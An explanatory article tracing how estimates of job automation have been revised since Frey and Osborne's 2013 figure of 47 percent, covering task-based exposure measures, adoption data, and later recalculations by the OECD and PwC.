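# How forecasts of job automation have been revised since 2013, and what their errors show

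## What an automation forecast measures

A forecast of job automation is an estimate of how much human work machines could do, how soon they will do it, or how many jobs will be lost as a result. Economists, consultancies, banks, government agencies and AI researchers have published many such estimates since 2013. They revised many of these after language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, reached the public in late 2022.

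The published figures vary widely. In 2013 Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University put 47 percent of US jobs at high risk, while a 2016 recalculation put the share at 9 percent. *Agents, robots, and us*, a McKinsey report (Yee, Madgavkar and colleagues, 2025), estimated that existing technology could in theory automate about 57 percent of US work hours. *The AI jobs transition framework*, an OpenAI report (Richmond, 2026), placed 18 percent of US jobs at relatively high risk in the short term. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries, who expected on average that AI would cut employment at their own firms by 0.7 percent over the next three years.

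The 47 and 9 percent figures conflict because they are estimates of the same thing made by different methods. Most of the other figures measure different things. The 57 percent is a share of hours and describes machines that exist now, while the 0.7 percent is a change in headcount over three years, so both could be correct.

### Tasks, occupations and O*NET

Nearly all of these estimates begin with tasks, which are units of work such as checking an invoice. An occupation is a set of tasks that many jobs share. Bookkeepers at thousands of firms, for example, check invoices, chase late payments and close the monthly accounts. Machines tend to take over some of those tasks and leave others, so to assess bookkeeping, a forecaster first needs a list of what bookkeepers do.

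Most researchers take their list of tasks from O*NET, the Occupational Information Network, a US government database that describes the tasks, skills and abilities of each occupation. The May 2026 version holds 1,016 occupation titles and 18,796 task statements, according to the National Center for O*NET Development's *O*NET Data Dictionary 30.3* (2026). The statements can be quite specific, such as "Calculate valve areas from blood flow velocity measurements" for cardiologists. For many occupations, people who do the job rate each task's relevance, its importance, and how often they do it, on a scale from yearly or less to hourly or more. A task counts as core if its relevance is at least 67 percent and its average importance is at least 3.0.

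Researchers then give every task a score between 0 and 1 for how far a machine could do it or help with it, and average the scores over the occupation:

*E* = *w*₁*s*₁ + *w*₂*s*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*s*ₙ

Here *s* is the score of a task and *w* is its weight, and the weights add up to 1. Some researchers derive the weights from O*NET's importance ratings and others from the time each task takes, so two teams can give every task the same score and still get different results for the occupation. The result, *E*, is the occupation's exposure, which measures how far its tasks overlap with what AI can do or help with. The formula does not include wages, prices or customers. For that reason, governments should not use exposure scores to forecast job losses, according to *Workers’ exposure to AI* (2026), a brief from the ILO, the United Nations' labor agency.

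### Potential, adoption and displacement

The 57 percent figure measures technical potential, which is the share of work that existing technology could do, whether or not anyone uses it for that. Yee and colleagues split about 800 occupations into roughly 2,000 activities, identified the abilities each activity needs, and compared them with the abilities machines have already demonstrated, in some cases only in a laboratory. They estimate that software could do the work in 44 percent of US work hours and robots in another 13 percent. The estimate excludes cost, so work that a robot could do counts in full even if the robot would cost ten times a worker's wage.

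Technical potential at a future date is a different quantity because it depends on inventions that nobody has made yet. Someone who expects machines to be able to drive a truck on any road by 2030 is predicting how fast research will progress, and that date may prove too early or too late.

Adoption, the actual use of a technology in workplaces, can trail potential by decades. Electricity took more than 30 years to spread, as Yee and colleagues point out, and in 2023 only about one company in five ran most of its applications in the cloud, a technology widely available since the mid-2000s. In March 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, compared potential with use. In computer and mathematical occupations, language models could in theory speed up 94 percent of the tasks, but use of Claude covered 33 percent. Other companies' models do some of the rest, so the true gap is probably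 smaller. A language model could also speed up the authorization of drug refills for pharmacies, but Anthropic had not observed Claude doing this. Legal limits, specialized software and the need for a person to check the output can hold back a use that is technically possible.

Adoption is also hard to count. The US Census Bureau regularly asks businesses whether they have used AI in the previous two weeks. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok 2026) reports that the share saying yes rose from 3.7 percent in September 2023 to about 10 percent in late 2025. In November 2025 the Bureau broadened the question from AI used in "producing goods or services" to AI used in any business function, and measured adoption jumped to about 18 percent. It had reached 24.6 percent by early October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, which tracks the Bureau's figures.

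The 18 percent figure is a share of firms, with each firm counted equally whatever its size. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, shows that weighting firms by their number of employees raises the figure to 32 percent. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) cites a survey of individuals in which about 41 percent reported using generative AI for work in November 2025. Among the executives whom Yotzov and colleagues surveyed, 69 percent said their firms used AI, though the executives' own use averaged only an hour and a half a week. A forecast of adoption therefore needs to specify whose use it covers and what kind of use.

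Displacement means workers losing their jobs because a technology does their work. So far, firms report little of it. Between November 2025 and February 2026, the Census Bureau asked firms how AI had affected their total employment over the previous six months. According to Tabarrok, 95.7 percent of answers indicated no change, 2.3 percent an increase and 2.0 percent a decrease. These answers probably miss some effects, because a manager may not think of a graduate the firm would have hired without AI.

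### An occupation of ten tasks

A hypothetical example shows how much these quantities can differ. Suppose home inspectors, who examine houses for buyers, do exactly ten tasks, each taking one hour per house.

| Task | Could existing AI do it? | Does AI do it in practice? |
|---|---|---|
| Book appointments | Yes | Yes |
| Turn site notes into a written report | Yes | Yes |
| Search permit records | Yes | No: the town keeps them on paper |
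| Find defects in photographs | Yes | No: the firm's insurer wants a person to look |
| Estimate repair costs | Yes | No: the software costs more than it saves |
| Answer buyers' questions | Yes | No: buyers prefer to ask the inspector |
| Crawl through the attic | No | No |
| Test the wiring and plumbing | No | No |
| Take moisture readings inside walls | No | No |
| Walk the buyer round the house | No | No |

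The occupation is 60 percent exposed and 20 percent automated. Whether it shrinks depends on how many inspections people buy, which the table does not show.

Suppose inspectors used to examine 100,000 houses a year at ten hours each, for a total of a million hours. With two tasks automated, each house takes eight hours. If the number of houses stayed the same, inspectors would work only 800,000 hours, and a fifth of them would have nothing to do. But at $50 an hour, and with software that costs next to nothing, the price of an inspection also falls from $500 to $400, so some buyers who used to skip the inspection now pay for one. The effect on employment depends on how many more houses are inspected, even though exposure and adoption are the same in every case. If the number rises to 130,000, inspectors work 1,040,000 hours and employment grows by 4 percent, but if it rises only to 110,000,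 they work 880,000 hours and employment falls by 12 percent. Employment stays the same at 125,000 houses.

Economists measure the buyers' response by the elasticity of demand, which is the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1 percent. When the price falls in proportion to the hours of labor, as it does here, employment grows if the elasticity is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1. Few occupations have good measurements, so Richmond had a language model, GPT-5.4, estimate the response to a 10 percent price cut for each of about 900. The model estimated that demand was among the least elastic for firefighters and among the most elastic for graphic designers and software developers. These are rough guesses. For teachers, the estimates ranged from 0.3 to 0.45, while an earlier economic study of Wisconsin had found 0.72.

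*How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* argues that the number of tasks in a job also matters. The inspectors gained from extra demand because each inspection still needed eight hours of a person's work. When a job has only one task, fully automating it leaves no work for a person, however many customers arrive.

The same invented occupation also helps explain why the published figures differ. A researcher who counts hours would report that AI could do 60 percent of the inspectors' work. A researcher who counts jobs, and calls a job "at risk" once machines could do more than half of its tasks, would report that 100 percent of the inspectors' jobs are at risk. With a threshold of 70 percent, the second researcher would report that none are.

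Exposure can also understate job losses. The ILO gives the example of typewriter mechanics, who lost their jobs when offices switched to word processors, although no machine had taken over tasks such as cleaning typebars and repairing ribbon mechanisms. Even careful scoring of a job's present tasks cannot capture this kind of loss.

### When a revision is an error

An estimate of present potential is wrong only if it was inaccurate about the machines of its own time. Forecasters often publish a higher number a few years later, and critics often take this as proof that the first was wrong, but machines may have improved in between. If a consultancy reports 50 percent one year and 57 percent three years later, both numbers may have been right when published. The consultancy may also have changed its definition, much as the Census Bureau changed its question. Yee and colleagues expect machines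 to improve, and write that their own figure needs regular updating.

A forecast can be checked if it names a quantity and a time. The Census Bureau collects such forecasts when it asks businesses whether they expect to use AI within six months. Their answers were too optimistic at first and later became fairly accurate. In the third quarter of 2023, they implied that the share of firms using AI would grow by more than 25 percent over six months, but it grew by 14 percent, as the technology news site TechInformed reported from a working paper by the US Bureau of Economic Analysis. At the beginning of 2025, about 9 percent of firms planned to use AI within six months, and adoption was in line with that by the end of June, according to the Federal Reserve (2026). In late 2025, just over 20 percent expected to use it, and just over 21 percent did.

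Forecasts stated as probabilities take more data to test. If a forecaster gives one occupation a 70 percent chance of automation by 2030 and it survives, the forecast may still have been sound, since it gave survival a 30 percent chance. If the forecaster gives the same 70 percent to a hundred occupations and only ten are gone by 2030, the method was flawed. A forecast without a date can't be tested, because an occupation that has survived so far may still disappear later. Whether a forecaster's revisions were predictable is a separate question that requires statistical tests.

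An automation forecast can be wrong about what machines can do, how quickly firms put them to use, or how employment then responds. The experts behind the 2013 figure assumed that most creative, social and non-routine cognitive tasks would stay out of machines' reach, which the ILO now considers an underestimate of what machines can do. Businesses in 2023 misjudged how quickly they themselves would put machines to use. People inside firms also disagree about the effect on employment. Yotzov and colleagues found that executives expected AI to cut jobs at their firms by 0.7 percent over three years, while employees expected it to add 0.5 percent.

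Employment figures alone rarely show which of the three was wrong. Anthropic cites a well-known attempt to measure how many US jobs could move abroad, which classed about a quarter as vulnerable. A decade later, employment in most of those jobs had grown healthily. Perhaps the work was harder to move than it looked, or firms chose not to move it, or they moved some of it and rising demand made up for the loss. Errors can also cancel out. A forecaster who underestimates what machines can do and overestimates how fast firms will adopt them may still predict the right number of jobs, but will have little reason to expect the next forecast to be as accurate.

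## 2003 to 2013: from routine tasks to 47 percent of jobs

Ten years before the 47 percent estimate, economists were studying how computers had already changed work. *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (Autor, Levy and Murnane, 2003) provided what became the standard explanation, based on the distinction between routine and nonroutine tasks. A task is routine if a machine can do it by following explicit rules a programmer has written, and nonroutine if nobody understands the rules well enough to write them. How often people do the task, or how dull they find it, does not matter. Monitoring the temperature of a steel finishing line is routine, while reading the handwriting on a check is nonroutine, even though most adults do it easily.

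Tasks such as driving are hard to program because, as the philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote, "we can know more than we can tell." Drivers cannot list all the rules they follow in city traffic, so programmers cannot write those rules into code. Autor and colleagues argued that computers replace people in routine tasks but make them more productive in nonroutine tasks that involve solving problems or dealing with people. For example, a thorough literature search improves a lawyer's research.

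| | Routine tasks | Nonroutine tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Information work | Record-keeping, calculation, bank telling: computers replace workers | Medical diagnosis, legal writing, selling, managing: computers help workers |
| Manual work | Sorting, repetitive assembly: computers replace workers | Cleaning, truck driving: computers have little effect |

They put the idea into an equation for the economy's output, *Q*:

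*Q* = (*R* + *C*)¹⁻ᵝ × *N*ᵝ

*R* is routine labor, *C* is computing, *N* is nonroutine labor, and β is a number between 0 and 1. The equation adds *R* and *C*, so a unit of computing can replace a unit of routine labor, and pay for routine tasks falls when computing gets cheaper. *N* multiplies the total, so cheap computing makes nonroutine workers more valuable. If β is one half, for instance, quadrupling *R* + *C* doubles the output that one extra unit of nonroutine labor adds.

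To test the theory, they combined US employment data from 1960 to 1998 with job ratings from the Dictionary of Occupational Titles, the predecessor of O*NET. From the 1970s on, routine tasks made up a shrinking share of Americans' work, and nonroutine analytic and interactive tasks made up a growing share. The shift was largest in the industries that computerized fastest, and it was small in the 1960s, before computers spread. They calculated that the model can explain 60 percent of the shift in demand toward college-educated workers between 1970 and 1998.

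This analysis covered the past and the limits of computers at the time. It leaves out neural networks, software that recognizes patterns, because, as a footnote explains, they were still under development and had so far played little part. That was reasonable for the years studied, but it left open what would happen to nonroutine work once such software performed well.

### Learning from examples

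With machine learning, engineers no longer have to write the rules. They give a program many examples and a measure of success, and the program adjusts itself until its answers fit the examples. Nobody needs to explain how people read handwriting if there are enough samples. Google could improve its translation software by comparing the output with United Nations documents, which human experts had translated into six languages.

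*Occupational Projections, Automation, and the Future of Work*, by Handel, a researcher at the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, begins the story in 2005, when five driverless vehicles finished a 132-mile off-road course. The winner relied on machine learning instead of hand-written rules. Only a year earlier, Levy and Murnane had written that it was hard to imagine discovering the rules for a left turn against oncoming traffic. They may well have been right, but machine learning made such rules unnecessary. By about 2010, image recognition, speech recognition and the sorting of legal documents were also improving quickly, and nearly all of these were nonroutine tasks. Tasks with clear rules were still easier to automate, but a lack of clear rules no longer protected a job from automation.

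### Three bottlenecks

In *The Future of Employment* (2013), the economist Frey and the machine learning researcher Osborne tried to work out what still protected a job from automation. They kept the 2003 equation but changed which work counted as safe. They argued that, given enough data, "it is largely already technologically possible to automate almost any task", except those that run into one of three engineering bottlenecks.

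One was perception and manipulation. Robots were poor at identifying objects in a cluttered room, gripping irregular shapes, and recovering after dropping something. Engineers could sometimes get around this by simplifying the task. The robot maker Kiva Systems, for example, put bar-code stickers on warehouse floors so that its robots could track their location. Private homes have no such markers, and Frey and Osborne thought engineers were unlikely to fully solve these problems within a decade or two.

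Creative intelligence was another bottleneck. Programs could easily produce something new, but they struggled to produce something good because people could not state their tastes clearly enough to encode them. The last bottleneck, social intelligence, covers negotiation, persuasion and care. Programs could not reliably read human emotion in real time, and they failed to pass as human even in typed conversation, because people have a lot of common sense that they find hard to put into words.

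These last two arguments are weaker than they look because they assume, as Polanyi did, that somebody must spell out human taste or common sense before a machine can use it. Frey and Osborne had dropped that assumption for handwriting and translation, where machines could learn from examples instead of rules, but they kept it for creativity and conversation. Language models later learned a good deal of both from examples of text, and Frey and Osborne reappraised these bottlenecks in 2023.

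### Labeling 70 occupations

Frey and Osborne quantified the bottlenecks using methods from research on which jobs could move abroad. The economist Alan Blinder had read job descriptions and scored each occupation by judgment, a method other researchers could not easily replicate. Others had calculated scores from standard job ratings alone, and some of their rankings put lawyers and judges among the easiest jobs to move abroad and data entry keyers among the hardest. Frey and Osborne combined the two approaches, using judgment for 70 occupations and ratings for the rest.

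A group of machine learning researchers made the judgments, drawing on a workshop at Oxford's engineering department. For each occupation, they read O*NET's description and list of tasks, then asked whether the tasks could be "sufficiently specified, conditional on the availability of big data", for "state of the art computer-controlled equipment" to perform them. They gave the occupation a 1 if the answer was yes for every task, allowing for some simplification, and a 0 otherwise. They labeled only the occupations they felt most confident about. Frey and Osborne do not explain how the researchers settled disagreements.

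Coelli and Borland (2019), in *Behind the headline number*, counted 37 ones and 33 zeros. Cashiers, dishwashers, taxi drivers and loan officers received a 1, while surgeons, clergy, plumbers and economists received a 0. They also sorted the list into the 2003 categories, which shows where the group departed from the routine-task model. The group labeled all but one of the 20 routine occupations automatable, the exception being plumbers. It also gave a 1 to 18 of the 50 nonroutine occupations, including technical writers and insurance underwriters. The real departure was larger, because this sorting treats bus and taxi drivers as routine workers, whereas Autor and colleagues had given truck driving as an example of nonroutine work.

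The question made a yes more likely because the group had to assume that the data existed, although collecting information is a large part of many jobs. Thirteen of the occupations labeled automatable were nonroutine and cognitive, and Coelli and Borland found that twelve of these were rated average or above for "getting information".

### From nine ratings to a probability

Frey and Osborne next chose nine O*NET ratings to represent the bottlenecks.

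| Bottleneck | O*NET ratings |
|---|---|
| Perception and manipulation | Finger dexterity; manual dexterity; cramped work space and awkward positions |
| Creative intelligence | Originality; fine arts |
| Social intelligence | Social perceptiveness; negotiation; persuasion; assisting and caring for others |

Eight of the ratings measure the level of ability or knowledge a job requires. For manual dexterity, screwing in a light bulb is an example of a low level, packing oranges quickly is a medium level, and performing open-heart surgery is a high level. The ninth rating measures how often workers have to squeeze into cramped spaces. Coelli and Borland counted 246 job characteristics in O*NET, and Frey and Osborne gave no detailed reason for choosing these nine. They could also have used writing or complex problem-solving to represent creativity.

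The next step was to find a pattern linking the ratings to the labels. For this Frey and Osborne used a Gaussian process classifier, a statistical method that learns from labeled examples. Each occupation can be pictured as a point whose position depends on its nine ratings. The method assumes that points close together probably have the same label. To score a new occupation, it combines the labels of the 70 known ones, giving the most weight to those with similar ratings. The result is a number, *f*, which is positive if the similar occupations mostly have a 1 and negative if they mostly have a 0. A standard formula turns *f* into a probability:

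*p* = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶠ)

An *f* of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, an *f* of 2.75 gives 0.94, and an *f* of −4.2 gives about 0.015. An occupation unlike any of the 70 also gets 0.5. The method can also detect when one variable's effect depends on another. For example, originality might matter a great deal in jobs that involve persuasion and hardly at all in others.

Frey and Osborne treated *p* as the probability that the occupation is automatable, although it is strictly the probability that the group would have given the occupation a 1. They justified this by regarding each label as an imperfect measurement of the truth, which no one could know until someone had automated the job.

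### Accountants and chief executives

Coelli and Borland list 17 O*NET tasks for accountants and auditors. Some are calculations and checks, such as verifying financial statements or matching inventory to the ledger. Others involve interviewing workers about compliance with the law and conferring with company officials. The group gave the occupation a 1, meaning its members thought equipment available in 2013 could do all of these tasks if it had the data. Coelli and Borland find this hard to believe because many of the tasks require interpreting how an organization is performing. The classifier still gave accountants a score of 0.94, because most occupations with similar ratings had also received a 1.

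The group gave a 0 to chief executives, whose work includes conferring with board members and negotiating contracts. One task that computers could not do was enough for a 0, even if they could do other parts of the job. The classifier's score for chief executives was 0.015. Low-risk occupations like this one tend to demand much more creative and social skill than high-risk ones. On a scale of 0 to 100, low-risk occupations average 51 for both originality and social perceptiveness, while high-risk ones average 32 and 37.

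Both were among the 70 labelled occupations. The other 632 had no label, so their scores depended entirely on the ratings. Telemarketers scored 0.99, the highest of all, although their work consists of persuading people. Frey and Osborne explain this by saying that some sales jobs involve contact with customers but don't require much social intelligence.

### How the scores became 47 percent

The 702 occupations covered 138 million jobs, or about 97 percent of US employment in 2010. Frey and Osborne called a score of 0.7 or more high risk and a score below 0.3 low risk. These cutoffs put 47 percent of the jobs at high risk, 19 percent at medium risk and 33 percent at low risk.

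The high-risk group contained most workers in transportation and logistics, most office and administrative support workers, and much of manufacturing. Frey and Osborne were surprised that it also contained many jobs in services, sales and construction. Scores were higher in occupations with lower pay and less education. Under the routine-task model, computers had mainly removed jobs in the middle of the pay scale, but Frey and Osborne predicted that low-paid workers would instead be the most exposed.

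The 47 percent is the share of jobs in occupations that score 0.7 or higher. All jobs in an occupation that scores 0.70 are included, just as they are at 0.99, while maids and delivery drivers, at 0.69, are left out entirely. Nothing in the method favors 0.7 over 0.5 or 0.9, but Coelli and Borland calculated that a cut-off of 0.5 would have put 64 percent of jobs at high risk, and a cut-off of 0.9 only 31 percent.

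### What the accuracy test measured

Frey and Osborne tested the classifier by training it on half of the 70 labels and comparing its scores with the other half, using a hundred random splits. They measured accuracy by the AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen occupation labelled 1 scores higher than a randomly chosen one labelled 0. Guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect classifier 1. Their classifier reached 0.894, against 0.827 for a simpler model that used a weighted sum of the nine ratings.

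This is a good result, but the hidden labels came from the same people as the visible ones. The test therefore shows that the group judged consistently, in a way that the nine ratings can capture, but not that it judged correctly. If the group had ignored machines altogether and given a 1 to every job with a low originality rating, the classifier would still have reproduced the labels very well, because it uses that rating. Handel makes the same criticism, noting that the study had "no external validation". The test also used only occupations that the group had found easy to judge, so the classifier may have been less accurate for the other 632.

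With 0.5 as the dividing line, the score contradicted the label for six of the 70 occupations. Surveyors and judicial law clerks had a label of 1 but scored below 0.5, while waiters, maids, hunters and trappers, and transportation managers had a label of 0 but scored above it. Frey and Osborne regarded such cases as likely corrections of human mistakes. Osborne and Frey later wrote in *Automation and the future of work* (2018) that the opening of Eatsa, a restaurant chain without waiters, had proved the algorithm right about waiters, whose score was 0.94. The chain shows that some restaurants can do without waiters, but it does not show that machines can do everything waiters do elsewhere, which was the standard the group had applied.

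The scores also conflict with the theory behind them, which treats dexterity as a bottleneck to automation. Under that theory, jobs that require more dexterity should score lower. Coelli and Borland found no clear relationship between dexterity and the 70 labels, and across all occupations, those that required more dexterity scored higher. Roofers, for instance, scored 0.90 and manicurists 0.95. Such jobs probably scored higher because they often require little originality or negotiation, and those ratings were much more strongly linked to the labels. A high score therefore mostly meant that a job required little creative or social skill.

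### A decade or two

Frey and Osborne wrote that the high-risk jobs were "potentially automatable over some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two". It isn't obvious where this horizon came from, since the group had judged what existing equipment could do if the data were available, and nobody had asked its members for a date. It also isn't clear when the period starts. It ends between 2023 and 2033 if counted from publication, but Handel counts from the 2010 employment data and gets 2020 or 2030.

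Frey and Osborne also suggested reading the probabilities as a rough timeline, with the highest-scoring jobs automated first. Since most occupations scored either very high or very low, they foresaw two waves of automation with a slower period between them. But a probability of 0.9 expresses confidence that a job is automatable, and even if that confidence is justified, the job may not be automated for decades. Coelli and Borland think so few occupations scored in the middle probably because of the method, which started with labels split almost evenly between ones and zeros and used a formula that pushes scores toward the extremes. In their 2018 essay, Osborne and Frey had instead attributed the pattern to the classifier's confidence, which they argued was supported by its accuracy on labels hidden from it.

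The 2013 paper clearly stated its limits: "We make no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated." Its estimates left out future wages, the price of machines, regulation, public resistance and any jobs that new technology might create. It also noted that automating some tasks may simply free workers for others. In the terms set out earlier, it estimated technical potential, not adoption or displacement.

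"Our study wasn't even a prediction," Osborne and Frey wrote in 2018, adding that it did not estimate the pace of automation. They compared it to an estimate someone might have made in 1900, when more than 40 percent of Americans worked in agriculture. Less than 2 percent do now, and the country did not run out of jobs.

Frey and Osborne are right that they never forecast unemployment, but their 2013 paper is bolder than this account of it. They wrote that "legal writing and truck driving will soon be automated", and that workers in most transportation, office and production jobs are "likely to be substituted by computer capital". Those are predictions, and "soon" is a claim about pace. The paper is most reasonably read as a loosely dated forecast of what machines would be able to do, not of how many people would lose their jobs.

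Most readers saw the 47 percent figure without its disclaimers. In 2015 Frey and Osborne worked with the BBC on an online tool called "Will a robot take your job?", according to a case study in the REF, the UK's national assessment of university research. People could look up their own occupation in the tool, but its title was about displacement, which the scores do not measure. Even Frey and Osborne's own institution, the Oxford Martin School, called the result a "startling prediction" in *Robot-proof* (2019).

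*The future of employment* was published in a journal in 2017 with the 47 percent unchanged (Frey and Osborne, 2017). It still used the 2010 job data and the labels from 2013, so anyone who cites it as a 2017 estimate is relying on judgments about machines made four years earlier.

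## 2014 to 2018: recalculating the 47 percent

Frey and Osborne published a score for each of their 702 occupations, so anyone with another country's employment figures could repeat the calculation for that country. Researchers began doing this within a year. They matched the US occupations to the country's own list, then added up the jobs in occupations that scored 0.7 or more.

In 2014 Pajarinen and Rouvinen estimated that about 35 percent of jobs in Finland were at risk of automation. The following year Brzeski and Burk, writing for the bank ING-DiBa, put the share in Germany at 59 percent. Bowles found shares between 45 and more than 60 percent across European countries, with the highest in the south. *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries* (Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn, 2016) reported these estimates before proposing a different method. Coelli and Borland list other replications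 of the 47 percent study for Australia, Norway, Japan, Singapore and South Africa, and for 40 developing countries covered by the World Bank.

Handel reports that the World Bank's figure was 48 percent after an adjustment for wages. An ILO report put 56 percent of jobs in five Southeast Asian countries at "high risk of displacement", although the scores do not measure displacement. The US method became so common in this field that the Pathways Commission's *Making sense of predictions about new technologies* (2019), a review about developing countries, begins by explaining it.

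The studies behind these similar warnings from many countries were not independent, so their agreement did not confirm the original estimate. A cashier in Helsinki or Hamburg counted as high risk because a group in Oxford had rated US cashiers as automatable in 2013. If the group was wrong about accountants, every study that reused its ratings repeated the mistake. An independent check would have needed new judges to rate the jobs again. In The Conversation, a news site written by academics, Coelli and Borland traced most of the headlines about mass job losses to the Oxford study.

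Apart from adjustments like the World Bank's, a replication for another country could differ from the US result only because of the country's mix of occupations or the way researchers matched job titles. The matching is rarely exact, because national lists classify jobs differently. Germany and Finland are both rich industrial economies, so it seems unlikely that their mix of occupations alone explains the gap between Germany's 59 percent and Finland's 35 percent.

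### From occupations to individual workers

In a paper for the OECD, Arntz and colleagues objected to the assumption that everyone in an occupation does the same work. They used PIAAC, an OECD survey that tests adults' skills and asks how often their work involves tasks such as selling, planning or solving problems. They converted the answers into shares of working time.

The survey does not measure automation, so they borrowed Frey and Osborne's scores. This was awkward because the survey data sorted workers into only 39 broad occupation groups. Someone recorded as a sales worker might be a cashier, a shop assistant or a telemarketer, each with a different score. Arntz and colleagues dealt with this in four steps:

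1. Give each US respondent all the scores that might apply, with equal weight.
2. Fit an equation that predicts the score from the respondent's tasks and other characteristics.
3. Compare each possible score with the prediction, and give more weight to those that are closer.
4. Fit the equation again with the new weights, and repeat until the weights settle.

The equation begins with a sum:

*z* = *b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + … + *b*ₙ*x*ₙ

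Each *x* is a characteristic of the worker or the job, such as the share of time spent presenting, and each *b* is its estimated effect. The formula that Frey and Osborne applied to *f* then turns *z* into a number between 0 and 1, which replaces the borrowed scores as the worker's final score. The score fell with more time spent influencing people, presenting, training others or programming, and rose with selling, exchanging information and working with the hands.

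Only 9 percent of US workers had a predicted score of 0.7 or more. Most of the predicted scores were well between 0 and 1, with an average of 0.38 and a median of 0.35, whereas Frey and Osborne's scores had clustered near the two ends.

Arntz and colleagues attribute the drop to hard-to-automate tasks within supposedly high-risk occupations. Frey and Osborne gave bookkeeping clerks a score of 0.98, yet only 24 percent of them do their jobs with neither group work nor face-to-face contact. For retail salespeople, who scored 0.92, the share is 4 percent. An essay from the think tank Policy Network adds that workers within an occupation seem to specialize in different niches that machines cannot fill.

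These examples are good evidence that jobs with the same title differ, but they do not explain the 9 percent very well. They come from a different survey, which had more detailed occupation codes. In the equation that produced the 9 percent, cooperating with others had almost no effect, and selling, which usually involves talking to customers, made a job look more automatable.

Arntz and colleagues then applied the US equation to workers in 20 other countries. The high-risk share ranged from 6 percent in Korea and Estonia to 12 percent in Austria, Germany and Spain. Earlier estimates had put it at 59 percent in Germany, now 12, and 35 percent in Finland, now 7. Austria's share was 3.2 percentage points higher than that of the US, but its different mix of occupations explained none of the gap. Austrians did more of the tasks that the equation linked to automation than Americans in the same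 occupations did. The earlier estimates could not have detected this difference, because they gave an occupation the same score in every country.

Two changes in method lowered the estimate from 47 to 9 percent. Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn-Weilage (2017) separated their effects in *Revisiting the Risk of Automation* by first giving the survey's workers the original occupation scores, which produced an estimate of 38 percent. About 9 points of the drop therefore came from moving to a survey with coarser occupation codes, and the other 29 from predicting a score for each worker.

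### How the 70 percent line moves the headline

A small invented economy shows how such a large drop can happen. It has five clerks, whose occupation scores 0.90, and five nurses, whose occupation scores 0.10. A researcher then replaces the two occupation scores with a predicted score for each worker.

| | Occupation scores | Predicted scores for each worker |
|---|---|---|
| Five clerks | 0.90 each | 0.75, 0.65, 0.65, 0.65, 0.60 |
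| Five nurses | 0.10 each | 0.40, 0.35, 0.35, 0.30, 0.30 |
| Average of all ten | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Share at 0.7 or more | 50 percent | 10 percent |
| Share at 0.5 or more | 50 percent | 50 percent |

The average risk has not changed, but the share of workers at high risk has fallen from 50 to 10 percent because four clerks are now just below the threshold. If the threshold were 0.5, that share would have stayed the same.

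Real differences among clerks cannot be the whole reason. If 0.90 was right for clerks on average, some should score higher and others lower, but their average should stay at 0.90. In the table it drops to 0.66. Predictions bunch together like this when an equation distinguishes poorly between clerks and nurses. If the survey answers contained no useful information, the best prediction would be 0.50 for all ten workers, and nobody would be classified as high risk. A low headline figure can therefore mean either that jobs within an occupation differ or that the equation predicts poorly.

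Coelli and Borland think the 9 percent estimate resulted mainly from poor prediction. In their view, 39 occupation groups and a fixed list of survey tasks could not capture how much automation risk differs between occupations. They object to the calculation, but they agree with Arntz and colleagues that automating an occupation is unlikely to remove every job in it.

### PwC's 38 percent

In a 2017 report for the consultancy PwC, *Will robots steal our jobs?*, Richard Berriman and John Hawksworth rebuilt the same dataset and reproduced the distribution of scores behind the 9 percent figure. They then ran the procedure with different sets of predictors. As the predictions improved, the scores moved from the middle back toward the two extremes, and more jobs crossed the 70 percent line. They concluded that the 9 percent figure was "an artefact" of the model.

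PwC kept the four-step procedure only for choosing among the possible occupation scores, and built a separate machine learning model to predict each worker's risk. Using this model, it estimated that 38 percent of jobs were at high risk in the US, 35 percent in Germany, 30 percent in the UK and 21 percent in Japan. PwC dated the risk to the early 2030s, in line with Frey and Osborne's "decade or two".

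The test shows that the 9 percent estimate depended heavily on the choice of predictors. It does not show that 38 percent is more accurate, because predictions were judged by how closely they matched Frey and Osborne's scores. A perfect match would give every worker their occupation's score and erase the differences between workers that the survey was supposed to reveal. PwC's US figure is the same 38 percent that Arntz and colleagues obtained from the occupation scores alone. That may be partly a coincidence, but PwC's headline figure is little evidence that individual workers' tasks made a difference.

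PwC's results also depend less on tasks than one might expect. In the UK, the model put 44 percent of jobs in wholesale and retail at high risk, against 17 percent in health and social work, although workers in both sectors spend their time on broadly similar kinds of task. PwC attributes the gap mainly to education. About 33 percent of health and social workers have a degree or higher qualification, compared with 15 percent in wholesale and retail.

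PwC's 2017 figures all described technical potential. Its *UK Economic Outlook* (2018) scaled the firm's estimates down "by a factor of two thirds" to allow for economic, legal and organizational barriers.

### The OECD's 14 percent

In *Automation, skills use and training* (Nedelkoska and Quintini, 2018), two OECD economists avoided the problem of coarse occupation codes by using the Canadian part of the same survey, which records occupations in more detail. They could therefore identify workers in the occupations that the Oxford group had labeled, instead of choosing among several possible scores. They estimated how the labels related to tasks resembling Frey and Osborne's three bottlenecks, and used the result to predict the risk of automation for individual workers in 32 countries. This assumes that a given set of tasks is as easy to automate in the other countries as in Canada.

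They put 14 percent of jobs at high risk, or more than 66 million workers, according to IZA World of Labor's *Developed economies less likely to lose jobs to automation than previously reported* (2018). National shares ranged from 6 percent in Norway to 33 percent in Slovakia. Axios' *A respite from the robots (but a retraining emergency)* (2018) reported a US figure of 10 percent.

Another 32 percent of jobs had a risk between 50 and 70 percent. Nedelkoska and Quintini expected these jobs to change significantly but not necessarily disappear. The median job had a risk of 48 percent. A high-risk threshold of 50 percent would have raised their headline figure from 14 percent to 46 percent. This is close to Frey and Osborne's 47 percent only by coincidence, because the studies covered different countries and the lower threshold would have raised Frey and Osborne's figure too. The choice of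 threshold affected the OECD headline more than most details of the model did.

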